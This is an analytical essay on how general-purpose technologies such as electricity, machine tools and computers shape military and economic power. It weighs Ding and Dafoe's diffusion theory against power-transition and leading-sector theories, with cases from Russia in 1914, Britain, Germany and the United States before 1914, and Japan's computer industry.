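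The Russian armed forces had tried hard to solve this problem by paying for research and foreign travel, training scientists, subsidizing domestic firms and testing new equipment. In some areas they did well. Russian electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1877 Japan sent a delegation to learn from the Russian Mine School. But the historian Jonathan Coopersmith describes the school's specialists as one of the few such groups in the country, and their skill with mines did not spread to the rest of the armed forces.

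The consequences were clearest at Tannenberg in August 1914, where German forces destroyed a Russian army and captured about 100,000 men. One of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a few manual Morse machines. The Russians also lacked the expertise to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans could read their marching orders. George Back, a senior American signals officer, and the historian George Thompson attributed the defeat largely to an almost total lack of signal communication.

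Tannenberg shows how much poor communications can harm an army, but it is weaker evidence of why Russia's were poor. The battle took place in the first month of the war, so the loss of imports can't explain much of the shortage. Russia could have bought more telephones from Germany or Sweden in peacetime, but its government evidently had other priorities. The failure to encrypt messages was partly due to poor training, since clerks can encipher a message with a codebook and a pencil. An army that cared more about signals might have done better with the same industry.

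Some of the British evidence is also indirect. Ding and Dafoe examined the files of more than 8,000 men who appealed against conscription at the Middlesex tribunal between 1916 and 1918. Among those who claimed that their civilian work was of greater national value, electrical workers made up a much larger share than workers in chemicals, steel or submarines. This is consistent with Britain relying on civilian electricians, but it may also reflect which trades were common in Middlesex.

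### The comparison with submarines

Russia was poorer than Britain in most respects, so its weakness in electricity might have been just one symptom of general backwardness. Ding and Dafoe test this explanation by looking at submarines, which arrived in the same period and also changed how wars were fought, but had very few civilian uses and do not count as a general-purpose technology. If poverty or conservative officers were the main cause of Russia's weakness in electricity, Russia should have lagged just as badly in submarines.

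Ding and Dafoe conclude that Russia was much closer to Britain in submarines than in electrification, and they attribute this to the narrower range of skills that submarines required. In 1912 Russia launched the first submarine designed to lay mines, the Krab. It began the First World War with 18 submarines, and its best classes were as good as their foreign counterparts. British submarines sank 15 merchant vessels in the Baltic during the war, and Russian submarines of the Bars class sank eight there in 1916–17. In the Black Sea, Russian submarines sank or captured 25 ships.

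The reasoning can be set out as a subtraction. Let $G_E$ be Russia's lag in electricity and $G_S$ its lag in submarines. Suppose that general backwardness adds an amount $B$ to both, and that weak electrical industry adds $I$ only to the first. Then

$$G_E-G_S=(B+I)-B=I$$

and whatever is left must come from industry. The subtraction works only if submarines do not depend on the electrical industry and general backwardness affects both technologies equally.

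Submarines depended on the electrical industry because they ran underwater on batteries and electric motors. The preprint by Ding and Dafoe lists them among electricity's applications and reports that Russian submarines suffered from their dependence on Germany for diesel-electric engines, which became obvious when war broke out. The published version moves this point to a footnote. The overlap does not favour the theory, since it should have made Russia's lag in submarines larger and so harder to distinguish from its lag in electricity. But it does show that industrial dependency can also hold back a narrow technology.

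The assumption that backwardness affects both technologies equally is a more serious problem. A small submarine force needs a few good shipyards and several hundred trained men, which even a poor country can find by concentrating its best people on the task. Equipping an army of millions with telephones and operators takes far more educated people, and a shortage of them is much of what backwardness means. General backwardness would therefore produce the same pattern that Ding and Dafoe attribute to the electrical industry. They could answer that this need for many skilled people is what distinguishes a general-purpose technology. That is true, but it means the case doesn't separate the effects of a shortage of electrical engineers from those of a shortage of educated people in general.

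The comparison also shifts between services, since Tannenberg was an army failure and submarines belonged to the navy. Naval forces also carried out the jamming of 1904, so the Russian navy may have been better than the army at handling new technology. The evidence is mixed, because the navy's reliance on German radio equipment hampered it in the same war with Japan. Still, the comparison was supposed to hold organization constant, and it does so only if we treat the Russian armed forces as one organization.

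The two gaps also lack a common scale, because electricity per person and the number of ships sunk measure different things. The number sunk depends on how many enemy ships were available to attack. The 15 sinkings in the Baltic are weak evidence about the British submarine force as a whole, most of which fought elsewhere.

The submarine evidence rules out only the crudest version of the backwardness explanation, in which Russia could not master any advanced technology. A better test would compare equally rich countries with different electrical industries, because the preprint claims that industrial dependency matters even among developed states. The US Navy offers a partial test, and the result is awkward for that claim. Fiske estimated in 1896 that Americans had invested many times more in electrical research and companies than in all the navy's ships. Yet the navy took about fifteen years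 to integrate radio because its officers resisted, while the British fleet had wireless equipment by 1900. A strong civilian industry may be necessary, but Horowitz's organizational capital still seems to determine how quickly an armed force adopts new technology.

### Does a general-purpose technology narrow the gaps?

Industrial dependency challenges the idea of leveling, in which a technology spreads quickly to states that were behind and narrows gaps in capability. Drezner (2019), in *Technological change and international relations*, argued that a technology's effects depend partly on its nature and partly on how far the public sector drives it. He expected general-purpose technologies to narrow these gaps more than prestige technologies such as space programmes. Private firms develop general-purpose technologies at fairly low fixed cost, so others can acquire them more easily, while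 prestige technologies require very large government spending.

Horowitz described a similar possibility for AI in 2018. If commercial companies continued to lead its development, and if armed forces could use algorithms close to the civilian ones, military AI would spread quickly and early adopters would find it hard to keep their advantage. He compared this with the competition in steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century. But the leaders would keep their advantage if the most important military applications came from secret military research, or if computing power cost so much that only the richest states and companies could afford it. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz leaned towards rapid spread, and expected AI's general-purpose character to limit first-mover advantages in most areas.

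Much of the disagreement is about what counts as adoption. For Ding and Dafoe, an army that buys one dynamo has not adopted electricity, because it has not changed how its branches work. Access to a technology may well spread quickly while full use of it spreads slowly. Russia in 1914, for example, had access to telephones and radios but used them badly. Drezner and Horowitz are more persuasive about how access spreads, but Ding and Dafoe better explain how use does.

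The evidence from civilian economies supports both sides. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, examines 31 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. It finds that developing economies still use new technologies only 53% as intensively as advanced ones. This gap has widened for older technologies, which is consistent with industrial dependency, but has begun to narrow for those that appeared after 2000, which is consistent with leveling. These are national figures, though, and an armed force may do better or worse than the economy around it.

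The published version of *Engines of Power* also qualifies its argument. It claims that a general-purpose technology will reinforce the existing military balance if the leading armed forces have stronger links to civilian industry than their challengers do. In 1914 that condition favoured Britain over Russia. But if a challenger has the better industry and an army able to use it, the technology should narrow the gap or even reverse it. The theory therefore predicts that military advantage will tend to follow civilian industry, as long as the armed forces can get what they need from it. That access isn't guaranteed. Horowitz noted in 2018 that DeepMind, then one of the leading AI laboratories, actively refused to work with armed forces.

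### A forecast for the 2050s

Applying the three features to AI, Ding and Dafoe expect the largest effects to come from many improvements in communications, intelligence, logistics and decision support, and expect autonomous weapons to matter less than most people suppose. Better manufacturing would add to military strength indirectly. They also expect major military effects to take longer than the ten or twenty years other scholars had predicted, a forecast they think confuses rapid progress in the technology with rapid adoption by armed forces. The current wave of AI began in the early 2010s with deep learning, a method of training large networks of simple computing units on data. If AI follows electricity's timetable, they write, its gestation could last until around the 2050s.

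That date is based on an assumed delay of about forty years, roughly the time between the first practical dynamos and the American productivity gains of the 1920s. That delay is economic, and military adoption took different lengths of time. The Royal Navy was using radio widely 26 years after Hertz's demonstration, and the same interval for AI would end in the late 2030s. Armed forces took about seventy years to electrify fully, from the dynamo to the Second World War, which for AI would mean the 2080s. The forecast is best read as a warning against expecting everything at once, not as a reliable date.

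Delays may also be getting shorter, as Ding and Dafoe acknowledge in a footnote. Fink and colleagues find that adoption lags fell from 50 years for technologies that appeared before 1950 to 15 years for those that appeared after 2000. A forecast based on the dynamo could therefore be decades too late, although a country can adopt a technology long before its armed forces reorganize around it.

The early evidence from military use of AI is mixed. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that AI has a growing role in American decision support and intelligence analysis, where Ding and Dafoe expected it to matter, and that wider adoption may prove harder, especially in physical autonomous systems. But it also describes AI-enabled command systems and cheap, semi-autonomous drones as already reshaping the battlefields of Ukraine and the Middle East. These changes have come sooner than the history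 of electricity would suggest, and the drones are weapons rather than tools for analysis or decision support.

Ding and Dafoe are cautious about generalizing from a single case. They note that AI differs from electricity in important ways, including the autonomy of some systems, and that military competition today may not resemble that of the late nineteenth century. Other research lends some support to both cautions. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* stresses that each such technology brings a distinct benefit, as steam did with power and the internet with communication. *Technological Change and the International System*, a 2021 article in *World Politics*, finds that over the past two hundred years countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated among states. Electricity spread among several competing great powers, so technologies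 may spread at a different pace when power is distributed differently.

Their advice on skills depends less on dates. They argue that armed forces will gain more from links to a large pool of competent AI engineers than from a few star researchers, because someone has to adapt general models to hundreds of particular military tasks. The history of electricity gives this some support. In 1899 the US Congress merged the navy's separate corps of engineers with its other officers, on the principle that every naval officer now had to be something of an engineer. But the case does not show that exceptional individuals were unimportant. In 1882 the navy, which offered no training in electricity, let the 28-year-old Fiske spend a year studying it in industry, and the naval writer Wayne Hughes thinks the navy never got a better return from graduate education.

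## Britain, Germany and the United States before 1914

Ding and Dafoe ask what an armed force can draw from the industry around it. Power-transition theory, leading-sector theory and Ding's diffusion theory address the prior question of how one country's economy overtakes another's and what happens when it does. All three rely heavily on evidence from about 1870 to 1914. Britain began that period as the leading industrial power and ended it with two formidable rivals, Germany and the United States. It then borrowed from the United States to fight Germany in the First World War.

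### Parity and dissatisfaction

A. F. K. Organski set out power-transition theory in *World Politics* (1958). He described the great powers as a hierarchy in which a dominant state arranges trade, alliances and rules to suit itself and its friends. States gain power mainly by industrializing, and they industrialize at different times. A latecomer with a larger population can therefore overtake an early starter without conquering anyone.

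The danger of war depends on both parity and dissatisfaction. A weak state can't overturn the existing order even if it is dissatisfied, and a strong state that is satisfied has no reason to try. The political scientist William Reed added in 2003 that states find it hardest to judge who would win when they are near parity. These arguments contradict the older balance-of-power idea that equality keeps the peace because nobody can count on victory.

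Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980). They measured power by gross national product (GNP), which is GDP plus net income from abroad, and counted two states as equal if the smaller had at least 80% of the larger's GNP. They divided the years since 1860 into periods of roughly two decades and recorded whether one state in each pair of leading contenders overtook the other and whether the two fought. One contender was overtaking the other in ten of the 20 resulting observations, and war followed in five of those ten. There was no war in the other ten observations.

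If five wars had fallen at random among the 20 observations, the chance of all five landing in the ten with an overtaking would have been

$$\binom{10}{5}\Big/\binom{20}{5}=\frac{252}{15504}\approx 1.6\%$$

The result is suggestive at best, because the five cases of war are not independent. Organski and Kugler counted only four wars as major (the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars), so at least one war must account for more than one of the five. If the five came from only two separate events, the chance would be about 24%. Even at face value, the result makes overtaking something like a necessary condition for war between contenders, not a sufficient one, since half of the overtakings passed peacefully.

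Organski and Kugler also changed the theory's timing. Organski had originally expected an impatient challenger to attack before it caught up, but in their later data war came after the overtaking. Henk Houweling and Jan Siccama repeated the test in 1988 with a different measure of power. They found the danger in overtakings among all the great powers, whereas Organski and Kugler had found it only among the strongest few.

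### Two overtakings and one war

The period before 1914 includes one case that supports the theory and one that is harder for it to explain. Ding (2021) collects the economic figures in *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, the doctoral thesis that became his 2024 book. In 1871 Germany's economy was about three-quarters the size of Britain's, and by 1913 it was about 14% larger. The American economy grew from 1.2 to about 3.4 times the size of Britain's.

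The 80% rule turns these figures into rough dates. Let $r$ be the ratio of a rival's GDP to Britain's. The two are at parity while

$$0.8\le r\le 1.25$$

because at 1.25 Britain has 80% of its rival's GDP. If $r$ rose at a steady rate between 1871 and 1913, Germany reached parity around 1878, passed Britain around 1900 and would have stayed within the range until about 1922. Real growth was bumpier than this, but the dates show how little the parity condition narrows things down. War was supposed to be possible for more than forty years, and something else had to decide when it came, if it came.

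On the same assumption, the United States left the range by about 1873. It had overtaken Britain in total GDP around the time of the American Civil War, before Ding's figures begin. The two countries had a serious crisis in that period, when an American warship stopped a British mail steamer, the Trent, in November 1861 and removed two Confederate envoys. Britain sent troops to Canada, and Abraham Lincoln's government released the envoys. By the next serious dispute, over Venezuela's border in 1895, the American economy was more than twice as large as Britain's.

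Part of the American puzzle comes from the choice of measure. Writers who treat the friendly settlement between 1895 and 1903 as a peaceful transfer of leadership are usually thinking of industrial efficiency or naval power, which shifted later than total output. By the measure Organski and Kugler used, the dangerous moment had passed decades earlier. The case therefore counts less against the theory, but the theory does not explain the later crises.

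Organski's own answer was that the United States was satisfied. It had grown rich under British-led trade and finance, it shared a language and many institutions with Britain, and it was busy settling a continent. He also allowed for the dominant state's flexibility, which Britain showed when it accepted arbitration over Venezuela and when it gave up, in 1901, its treaty right to share control of any canal across Central America.

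This is plausible, but *The War Ledger* had no separate measure of satisfaction, and calling the Americans satisfied because they did not fight is circular. Later researchers proposed ways to measure satisfaction independently. Woosang Kim compared a challenger's alliances with those of the dominant state, which helps with Germany but hardly with the United States, since it had no alliances. Douglas Lemke and Suzanne Werner (1996) looked for unusually fast military build-ups. Germany's naval laws of 1898 and 1900 fit that well, but the United States was also building battleships from 1890 and had one of the world's largest navies by 1907. On this test it may look dissatisfied too, yet the British still chose to accommodate it.

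Ding complains that writers on power transitions have focused mostly on Britain and Germany and neglected the American rise. He quotes the historian Paul Kennedy, who called American growth the most decisive change of the period for the future. Scholars trying to explain a world war naturally focus on the two powers that fought, but the neglect matters because the peaceful American case shows how much their theory relies on a rising power's dissatisfaction to explain war.

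### Gilpin's costs and benefits

Gilpin (1981), in *War and Change in World Politics*, used economists' reasoning to explain why rising states want to change the international order. A state tries to do so when its relative power has grown or the cost of change has fallen, and it continues until the cost of further change equals the benefit. What counts as a benefit depends on the state's interests and the norms of its time.

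Technology affects both sides of this calculation. A new industry can make a state richer and therefore more able to press its demands, and a railway or steamship can make it cheaper to move an army. As Monteiro summarizes the argument in a review, the spread of technology and production makes states grow at different rates, which shifts material capabilities and allows new great powers to emerge. The leading state can't stop others from adopting its methods, and it keeps paying for the navy, bases and allies that maintain the old order.

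Gilpin's account explains Britain's behaviour towards the United States better than a simple parity rule does. Resisting the Americans in their own hemisphere was becoming very expensive, and Britain was also worried about Germany, which was much closer. It gave way to the Americans in the Western Hemisphere, allied with Japan in 1902 and settled colonial disputes with France in 1904. Gilpin treated this sort of retrenchment as one of the choices open to a declining power.

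By a "law" he meant a tendency that other developments might counteract, and he wrote that his framework, like nearly all social science, was not predictive. He could explain why some adjustment to German and American growth was coming, but not which of the two would go to war. Ikenberry, in *Power, Order, and Change in World Politics*, objects to his view of history as a repeating cycle, arguing that large changes in technology, states and societies are not cyclical, so a future order never simply reproduces a past one. That seems right about technology, since the changes under way in 1890 did not repeat those brought by the cotton mill.

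### New industries and German dyes

Organski and Gilpin take uneven growth as their starting point, and leading-sector theory tries to explain what causes it. Rasler and Thompson, two of its proponents, assume that major technological innovations drive long-term growth, and they criticize economists for concentrating on the short term. George Modelski and William Thompson set out the fullest version of the theory in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996).

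In their account, innovations arrive in clusters and create new, very fast-growing industries. The country that pioneers them has few competitors at first, so it earns monopoly profits. Those profits pay for a navy and a worldwide presence, which help it win the next great war and lead the order that follows. Other countries then learn the same techniques, the industries mature, and the advantage fades. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes Daniel Drezner, who describes the condition for this leadership as "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

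Scholars usually name steel, chemicals and electrical equipment as the leading sectors of 1870–1914, and some add cars. Chemicals are the favourite example. Wei and Solingen, in the reviews by Drezner and colleagues, call Germany's rise through the industry a paradigmatic case for leading-sector theory. German firms were the first to build scientific research into production. The chemist Adolf von Baeyer synthesized indigo, the most important natural dye, in 1880, and the company BASF was selling an artificial version by 1897. World output of dyestuffs grew by more than 4,000% between 1876 and 1913. By the end of that period, Germany was making 140,000 tons a year, more than 85% of world output.

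Germany had a near-monopoly in chemicals, but it did not become the leading economy. Before the war, its GDP per head never came close to Britain's, let alone that of the United States. Modelski and Thompson can account for this because they expected leadership to pass to the United States, and Thompson had argued in 1990 that the Americans held the largest share of fundamental innovations after 1850. German chemicals are therefore evidence for one version of leading-sector theory and rather awkward for another. Since supporters of the theory can pick either rival by choosing the sector, it needs a rule for weighing sectors against one another.

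### What Ding changes

Ding thinks the theory gives too much weight to where a technology is invented and too little to how widely it spreads. He contrasts it with his diffusion theory on three points.

| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains come | Early, while the industry is new | Decades later, after other industries have adapted |
| Where the advantage comes from | Inventing first and earning monopoly profits | Spreading the technology further than rivals do |
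| How many sectors grow | A few new industries | Many industries that use the technology |

In his book, Ding asks how new technology could have given Britain a productivity lead, if technology was the cause. He said in an interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he was not trying to give an overarching explanation of Britain's earlier rise to great power status. The same limit applies to the American case.

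His timing argument is strongest for the United States. American chemical output was worth only $92.1 million in 1905, compared with about $330 million for tobacco. The country had seven dye makers in 1914, and the British blockade of German shipping soon left it short of dyes. Chemical methods later spread through food processing, glass, oil refining and many other industries. That spread depended on the idea of unit operations, which breaks any chemical process into common steps such as condensing and crystallizing, so an engineer who has learned the steps can work in any of these industries. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology began to teach the idea in the 1920s, after the United States had already overtaken Britain.

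Ding is less convincing on Germany. According to leading-sector theory, an industry grows fastest when it is young, and Ding objects that German chemical production grew faster in 1935–51 than in 1895–1913. By his figures, it grew by a factor of 2.4 in the earlier period and 2.6 in the later one, or about 5% and 6% a year. But it grew by about 2% a year from 1913 to 1935, and by less than 4% a year over 1913–51 as a whole, which is slower than before the First World War. Wars and a depression explain some of this, but they also make 1935–51 a strange period to use as evidence. World dye production, most of which was German, had also been growing by over 10% a year since 1876, as leading-sector theory predicts for a young industry.

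The better objection is that dyes did little for other industries. Cheaper blue dye helped cloth makers but did not change how anyone made boots or ploughs. This objection, however, applies only to productivity. In 1913 BASF opened a plant at Oppau that made ammonia from nitrogen in the air. When the wartime blockade cut off nitrates from Chile, synthetic ammonia kept German farms and munitions factories supplied. The chemical industry therefore helped Germany fight for four years, although it contributed little to national income.

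### Machine tools and interchangeable parts

Ding's own candidate is interchangeable manufacture. In the early nineteenth century a gunsmith filed each part by hand until it fitted the parts around it, and a part from one gun would often not fit another. Interchangeable manufacture replaced the file with a sequence of machine tools, each set up for one operation, such as cutting a slot or drilling a hole, so that every piece came out nearly the same. Workers could then assemble the parts with little fitting, and an owner could replace a broken part from stock.

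American government armouries developed crude versions of these tools early in the century, and between 1840 and 1880 independent firms began making them for sale. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg showed that this mattered because makers of guns, sewing machines and bicycles all had to cut and shape small pieces of metal accurately, so a toolmaker who solved a problem for one customer could sell the solution to the next. The universal milling machine of 1861, for example, was first built to cut the grooves in drills for musket makers, but makers of many other goods soon used it too.

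A committee of British engineers toured American factories as early as 1854, and the government bought American machinery for its rifle works at Enfield. Britain therefore had access to the technology, and some of its own machinery was excellent. In Ding's account, the Americans were better at fitting machine tools into almost every branch of industry, though they did not make the most advanced machines.

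The timing of machine tools fits Ding's theory. They had been developing since the 1830s and 1840s, so their long-delayed gains arrived before 1914, while electricity, chemicals and the internal combustion engine were still too new to have changed whole economies. The fit is perhaps a little too easy, because if a theory expects gains after several decades, one can usually find some technology of that age to match it. Richard Lipsey and his colleagues called machine tools only a "near" general-purpose technology because they were used mostly in manufacturing. Ding answers that mechanization also reached farming and other sectors.

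Ding concedes that steel, a leading sector, also contributed substantially to American growth before 1914. American steel output rose about 450-fold between 1870 and 1913, compared with more than 100-fold in Germany. He treats steel as part of the history of machine tools because it mattered through the things people cut and shaped from it. This is reasonable as economic history, but it makes the test of the two theories less clear, since the timing of steel's growth supports leading-sector theory and Ding counts steel as evidence for his own.

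Size causes a similar problem. American machine-tool output was worth only about $31.5 million in 1914, roughly a third of the chemical output that Ding thinks too small to have mattered in 1905. He would have to reply that the size of the producing industry is a poor guide, because a machine tool's value lies in what other industries make with it. But then he can't use size against chemicals either, and has to rely on the argument, which is a good one, that few American industries had taken up chemical methods by 1914.

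### Many ordinary engineers

Ding attributes the American advantage to skill infrastructure. Each factory needed someone to choose the machines, arrange them, keep them accurate and train the people who ran them, so a country needed many competent mechanical engineers.

German institutions excelled at science, and the country's universities and company laboratories trained research chemists whom nobody else could match. American institutions were more practical and more dispersed. Ding points to technical high schools, specialized university courses, institutes for particular trades and associations of toolmakers. He stresses the land-grant universities in an interview with Schneider, *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, because they trained mechanical engineers all over the country and not only at elite institutions. Congress created these universities through the Morrill Act of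 1862, which gave the states federal land to pay for colleges teaching agriculture and the mechanic arts. The country had six engineering schools in 1862 and 126 by 1917.

In 1864, for example, the Philadelphia toolmaker William Sellers proposed a standard screw thread for American industry. Britain already had a good standard, designed by Joseph Whitworth, but its rounded thread was difficult to cut. Sellers argued that an ordinary machinist could make his flat-topped thread accurately with fewer tools. His standard spread to the US Navy and the American railways, and bolts from one workshop began to fit nuts from another.

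The schools can't explain how the system began, though. The British committee admired it eight years before the Morrill Act, and most of the mechanics the committee met had learned their trade in workshops. Schools may have helped the system spread later, when workshops could no longer meet the demand for engineers. Germany also trained many engineers at its technical colleges, so it differed from the United States in the breadth and emphasis of its training.

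American mechanization has other explanations too. Labour was scarce and expensive, which gave owners a reason to buy machines regardless of what schools taught. The economic historian Gavin Wright found in 1990 that American manufactured exports were most distinctive for their heavy use of natural resources, which the country had in abundance. The enormous home market also helped make mass production profitable. Resistance to change from vested interests may have mattered as well, but Schneider records Ding saying that he prefers to study skills partly because vested interests are hard to measure and compare across countries. I think Ding's theory has to treat skill infrastructure as one of several causes.

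### The productivity figures

The figures Ding collects do show the United States in front by 1913, and they show how far Germany still had to go.

| Measure (Britain = 100) | United States, 1870s | United States, about 1911–13 | Germany, 1870s | Germany, about 1911–13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total GDP | 120 | 340 | 75 | 114 |
| GDP per head | 87 | Well above 100 | 50 | 70 |
| Output per worker | 90 | 118 | 60 | 76 |

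Manufacturing shows a similar pattern. The United States made 36% of the world's industrial output in 1913, more than Germany (16%) and Britain (15%) together. Its industrial output per head was about 10% above Britain's, while Germany's was about a quarter below. Germany passed Britain in output per industrial worker before 1911, so the claim that it never caught up holds for the whole economy but not for industrial productivity.

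Ding reports in his 2024 book that by 1907 American industry used more than twice as much machinery per worker as British or German industry. This fits his account of where machine tools were adopted.

One measure points the other way. Total factor productivity is the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital together. In a standard formula, with $Y$ for output, $L$ for labour, $K$ for capital and $A$ for total factor productivity,

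$$\frac{Y}{L}=A\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of capital in production. Around 1910 American output per worker was about 1.18 times the British figure, but American total factor productivity was only a little over 0.9 times. Dividing one by the other leaves a factor of about 1.3 for capital. On these numbers, American workers produced more because they had more equipment, and the country was still slightly less efficient at using what it had. Ding warns that estimates of capital in this period are unreliable, and by 1920 the United States led on this measure too. Still, a theory about using technology well would have been happier with an earlier lead.

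The economic historian Stephen Broadberry, who compiled the figures for output per worker, concluded in a 1998 article that the United States and Germany overtook Britain mainly by moving workers out of agriculture and improving their services, rather than by improving their relative position in manufacturing. American factory workers already produced about twice as much as British ones around 1870, and the ratio was much the same forty years later. This is a more serious difficulty for Ding, because interchangeable manufacture can help explain that lead but doesn't easily explain why the whole economy moved ahead between 1890 and 1910, when the lead in factories was hardly changing. Ding can reply that mechanized farming released workers for other jobs, and that machine-made equipment helped offices and railways as well as factories. Settling the matter would require tracing the gains in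 services back to particular machines.

### The view from 1890

An observer in 1890 who knew these theories and wanted to predict who would lead in 1914 would not have learned much by extending the trend. American output per worker had risen from 90% to 94% of Britain's in twenty years, and another twenty years at that pace would have brought it to just under 99%. Germany's had risen from 59.5% to 60.5% of Britain's. Nearly all the change in both countries' positions relative to Britain came after 1890.

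An observer using power-transition theory in 1890 would have compared total GDP, where the United States was already far ahead and Germany was at roughly 90% of the British level. The observer would have been right about the order of size in 1914, and would also have considered Britain and Germany a dangerous pair if Germany was dissatisfied. But German dissatisfaction was difficult to see in 1890. Germany had not yet begun its battle fleet, and in July Britain amicably gave it the North Sea island of Heligoland in return for German claims in East Africa. Five years later, Britain was in a quarrel with the United States. Using Gilpin's framework, the observer would have correctly suggested that Britain's commitments were becoming too expensive, but could not have used it to name a successor.

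Leading-sector theory would have predicted a different economic leader depending on the industry chosen. An analyst who looked at dyes would have picked Germany, which still dominated that industry in 1914, while one who looked at steel would have picked the United States, whose steel output had already passed Britain's. The United States did lead in total output and output per worker. Germany's lead in chemicals did not extend to its economy as a whole.

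Ding's theory predicts productivity best, provided that the observer had known to look at machine tools and the training of ordinary mechanics. Few people in 1890 would have focused on these while electric light was spreading through the cities. Applied to machine tools and mechanics, the theory predicts that the United States would be more productive than Germany. GDP per head and output per worker support this prediction, but total factor productivity does not, at least before the war.

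An observer could not have inferred from this who would be strongest on the battlefield in August 1914. Germany mobilized nearly four million men that month, while the American regular army had fewer than 100,000 and was smaller than Belgium's field army. American industry mattered a great deal once the government began converting it to war production in 1917. German leaders knew that it might, and they resumed unrestricted submarine warfare that February because they expected to defeat Britain before the Americans could arrive in strength.

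## Japan's computer industry and the American lead

Under leading-sector theory, Japan seemed likely in 1985 to overtake the United States. Its firms led the world in televisions and other consumer electronics, and by the late 1980s they sold about half of the world's semiconductors, the chips that computers run on. Wellisz recalls that American policymakers feared these pioneer industries would make Japan the world's leading economic power. They did not, and this is the only one of Ding's three historical cases in which no country overtook the leader.

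Japan did come close to catching up with the United States. In the Economic Innovation Group's podcast interview *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), Ding says Japan's productivity started at about 30% of the American level and came within 5% of it at its closest. Replying to critics in the October 2025 roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, he says that in the first half of the 1990s Japan's GDP reached 71% of the American figure and its GDP per head about 85%.

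Those last two figures must come from different ways of converting yen into dollars. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so a GDP of 71% of the American level would mean a GDP per head of about 142%, not 85%. The 71% fits market exchange rates in 1995, when the yen was very strong, and the 85% looks like a figure adjusted for Japan's high prices. At market rates, Japan had already passed the United States in GDP per head, so the claim that it never caught up depends on adjusting for prices, which is the right thing to do when comparing productivity.

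### Making computers and using them

Leading-sector theory, as Ding describes it to The Wire China, treats a country like a firm with a few years to sell a new product at monopoly prices. Japan had such an opportunity, and Ding's thesis finds that its leading sectors grew faster than those in the United States between 1960 and 1990. But in the 1990s Japan's catch-up stalled, and the country fell further behind the United States in computerization, the spread of computers through the economy.

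Ding thinks the second fact explains the first. A wholesaler that moves its stock records onto a computer can order less and deliver sooner, but only after someone has adapted the software to the business and the staff have changed how they work. Such changes across banks, shops, hospitals and offices could raise productivity far more than the profits of a few electronics companies could. But as Ding says, a small Japanese firm installing its first computerized information system was never going to make as much news as a popular Japanese television. Japan's service industries lagged well behind its exporters.

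He attributes the American advantage to the number of people who could do this work. American universities set their own courses and could expand computer science as demand changed. Japan's education ministry tried to control the software engineering curriculum centrally and to build a few centres of excellence. He argues that Japan could neither train nor attract enough software engineers.

Ding's interviewer at The Wire China pointed out that Japan was rich too, so income could not explain its slow adoption. Ding agreed that many things affect diffusion, including income, common technical standards and competition between firms, and said Japan was "maybe" closer to the United States on some of them. He singles out skills partly because talent affects everything else. This is a good reason to study skills, but it isn't evidence that they mattered most in Japan. Standards may have mattered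 a great deal. Until about 1990, personal computers generally needed special hardware to handle Japanese text, and rival makers' machines could not run one another's programs, so a manager might sensibly have waited even if universities were producing plenty of software engineers.

The comparison also depends on what counts as adopting computers. Japan had more industrial robots than any other country, and since computers control robots, Japanese factories were leaders in adoption by that measure. In the roundtable, the historian Victor Seow asks what counts as successful uptake and who decides. Ding can answer, probably rightly, that most people in a rich country work in services, where robots were of little use. But that answer narrows the claim, since it means Japan was weak in office computing rather than in computing as a whole.

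Bresnahan and Trajtenberg gave semiconductors as an example of a general-purpose technology, alongside the steam engine and the electric motor. If they were right, Japan led in producing the general-purpose technology itself. This supports Ding's argument, because it suggests that a country can make the technology very well and still gain less than a country that uses it more.

Japan dominated memory chips and televisions, but American firms dominated microprocessors, operating systems and packaged software, which were also new and fast-growing. Some scholars called this combination "Wintelism", after Microsoft's Windows and the chip maker Intel, and Ding's thesis has a section on it. Leading-sector theorists can argue that these were the sectors that counted, and that the United States therefore kept its lead for the reason their theory gives. The result depends on which sectors are chosen,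 as it did with steel and dyes before 1914. To rule out the leading-sector explanation, Ding needs to show that the American gains came mainly from firms that used computers, since monopoly profits at Microsoft and Intel would not make a hospital or a supermarket more productive.

### Was Japan ever going to overtake?

David Kang, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, doubts that a theory of technology is needed to explain the Japanese case. He gives Japan 130 million people in the 1990s and the United States 350 million, so Japan would have needed nearly three times the American GDP per head to have an economy of the same size. His American figure is too high by tens of millions. Ding corrects the comparison, noting that Japan had about half the American population. Japan would then have needed about twice the American GDP per head, which no country of its size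 was likely to achieve.

Ding replies that he is explaining differences in productivity among great powers, and that he identifies great powers by economic size and efficiency together. All the countries he studies, including Japan in the 1980s and 1990s, were among the top six on such a measure. He cites Beckley's, which multiplies GDP by GDP per head. Let $p$ be a country's population and $y$ its GDP per head, each as a multiple of the American figure. Its GDP is then $py$ and its score is

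$$py\times y=py^2$$

With $p=0.5$, Japan would have matched the American score at $y=\sqrt{2}$, or about 141% of American GDP per head. The measure lowers Kang's threshold from 200% to 141%, which is still very high. Ding's reply is therefore much weaker for power than for productivity, where Japan could plausibly have taken the lead. If Japan had been 10% more productive per head than the United States, it would still have had only about 60% of the American score.

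Kang also argues that China has better prospects than Japan had, because with four times the American population it needs only a quarter of America's GDP per head to match its total GDP. By Beckley's measure, it would need half. Ding adds that China today, with a GDP of about 65% of America's, has further to go than Japan did at its peak, though whether that is true depends on how GDP is converted into a common currency.

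| Conversion (United States = 100) | Japan's GDP | Japan's GDP per head | Japan's score | China's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market exchange rates | 71 | 142 | 101 | About 10 in 2026 |
| Adjusted for prices | 43 | 85 | 36 | Over 25 in 2024 |

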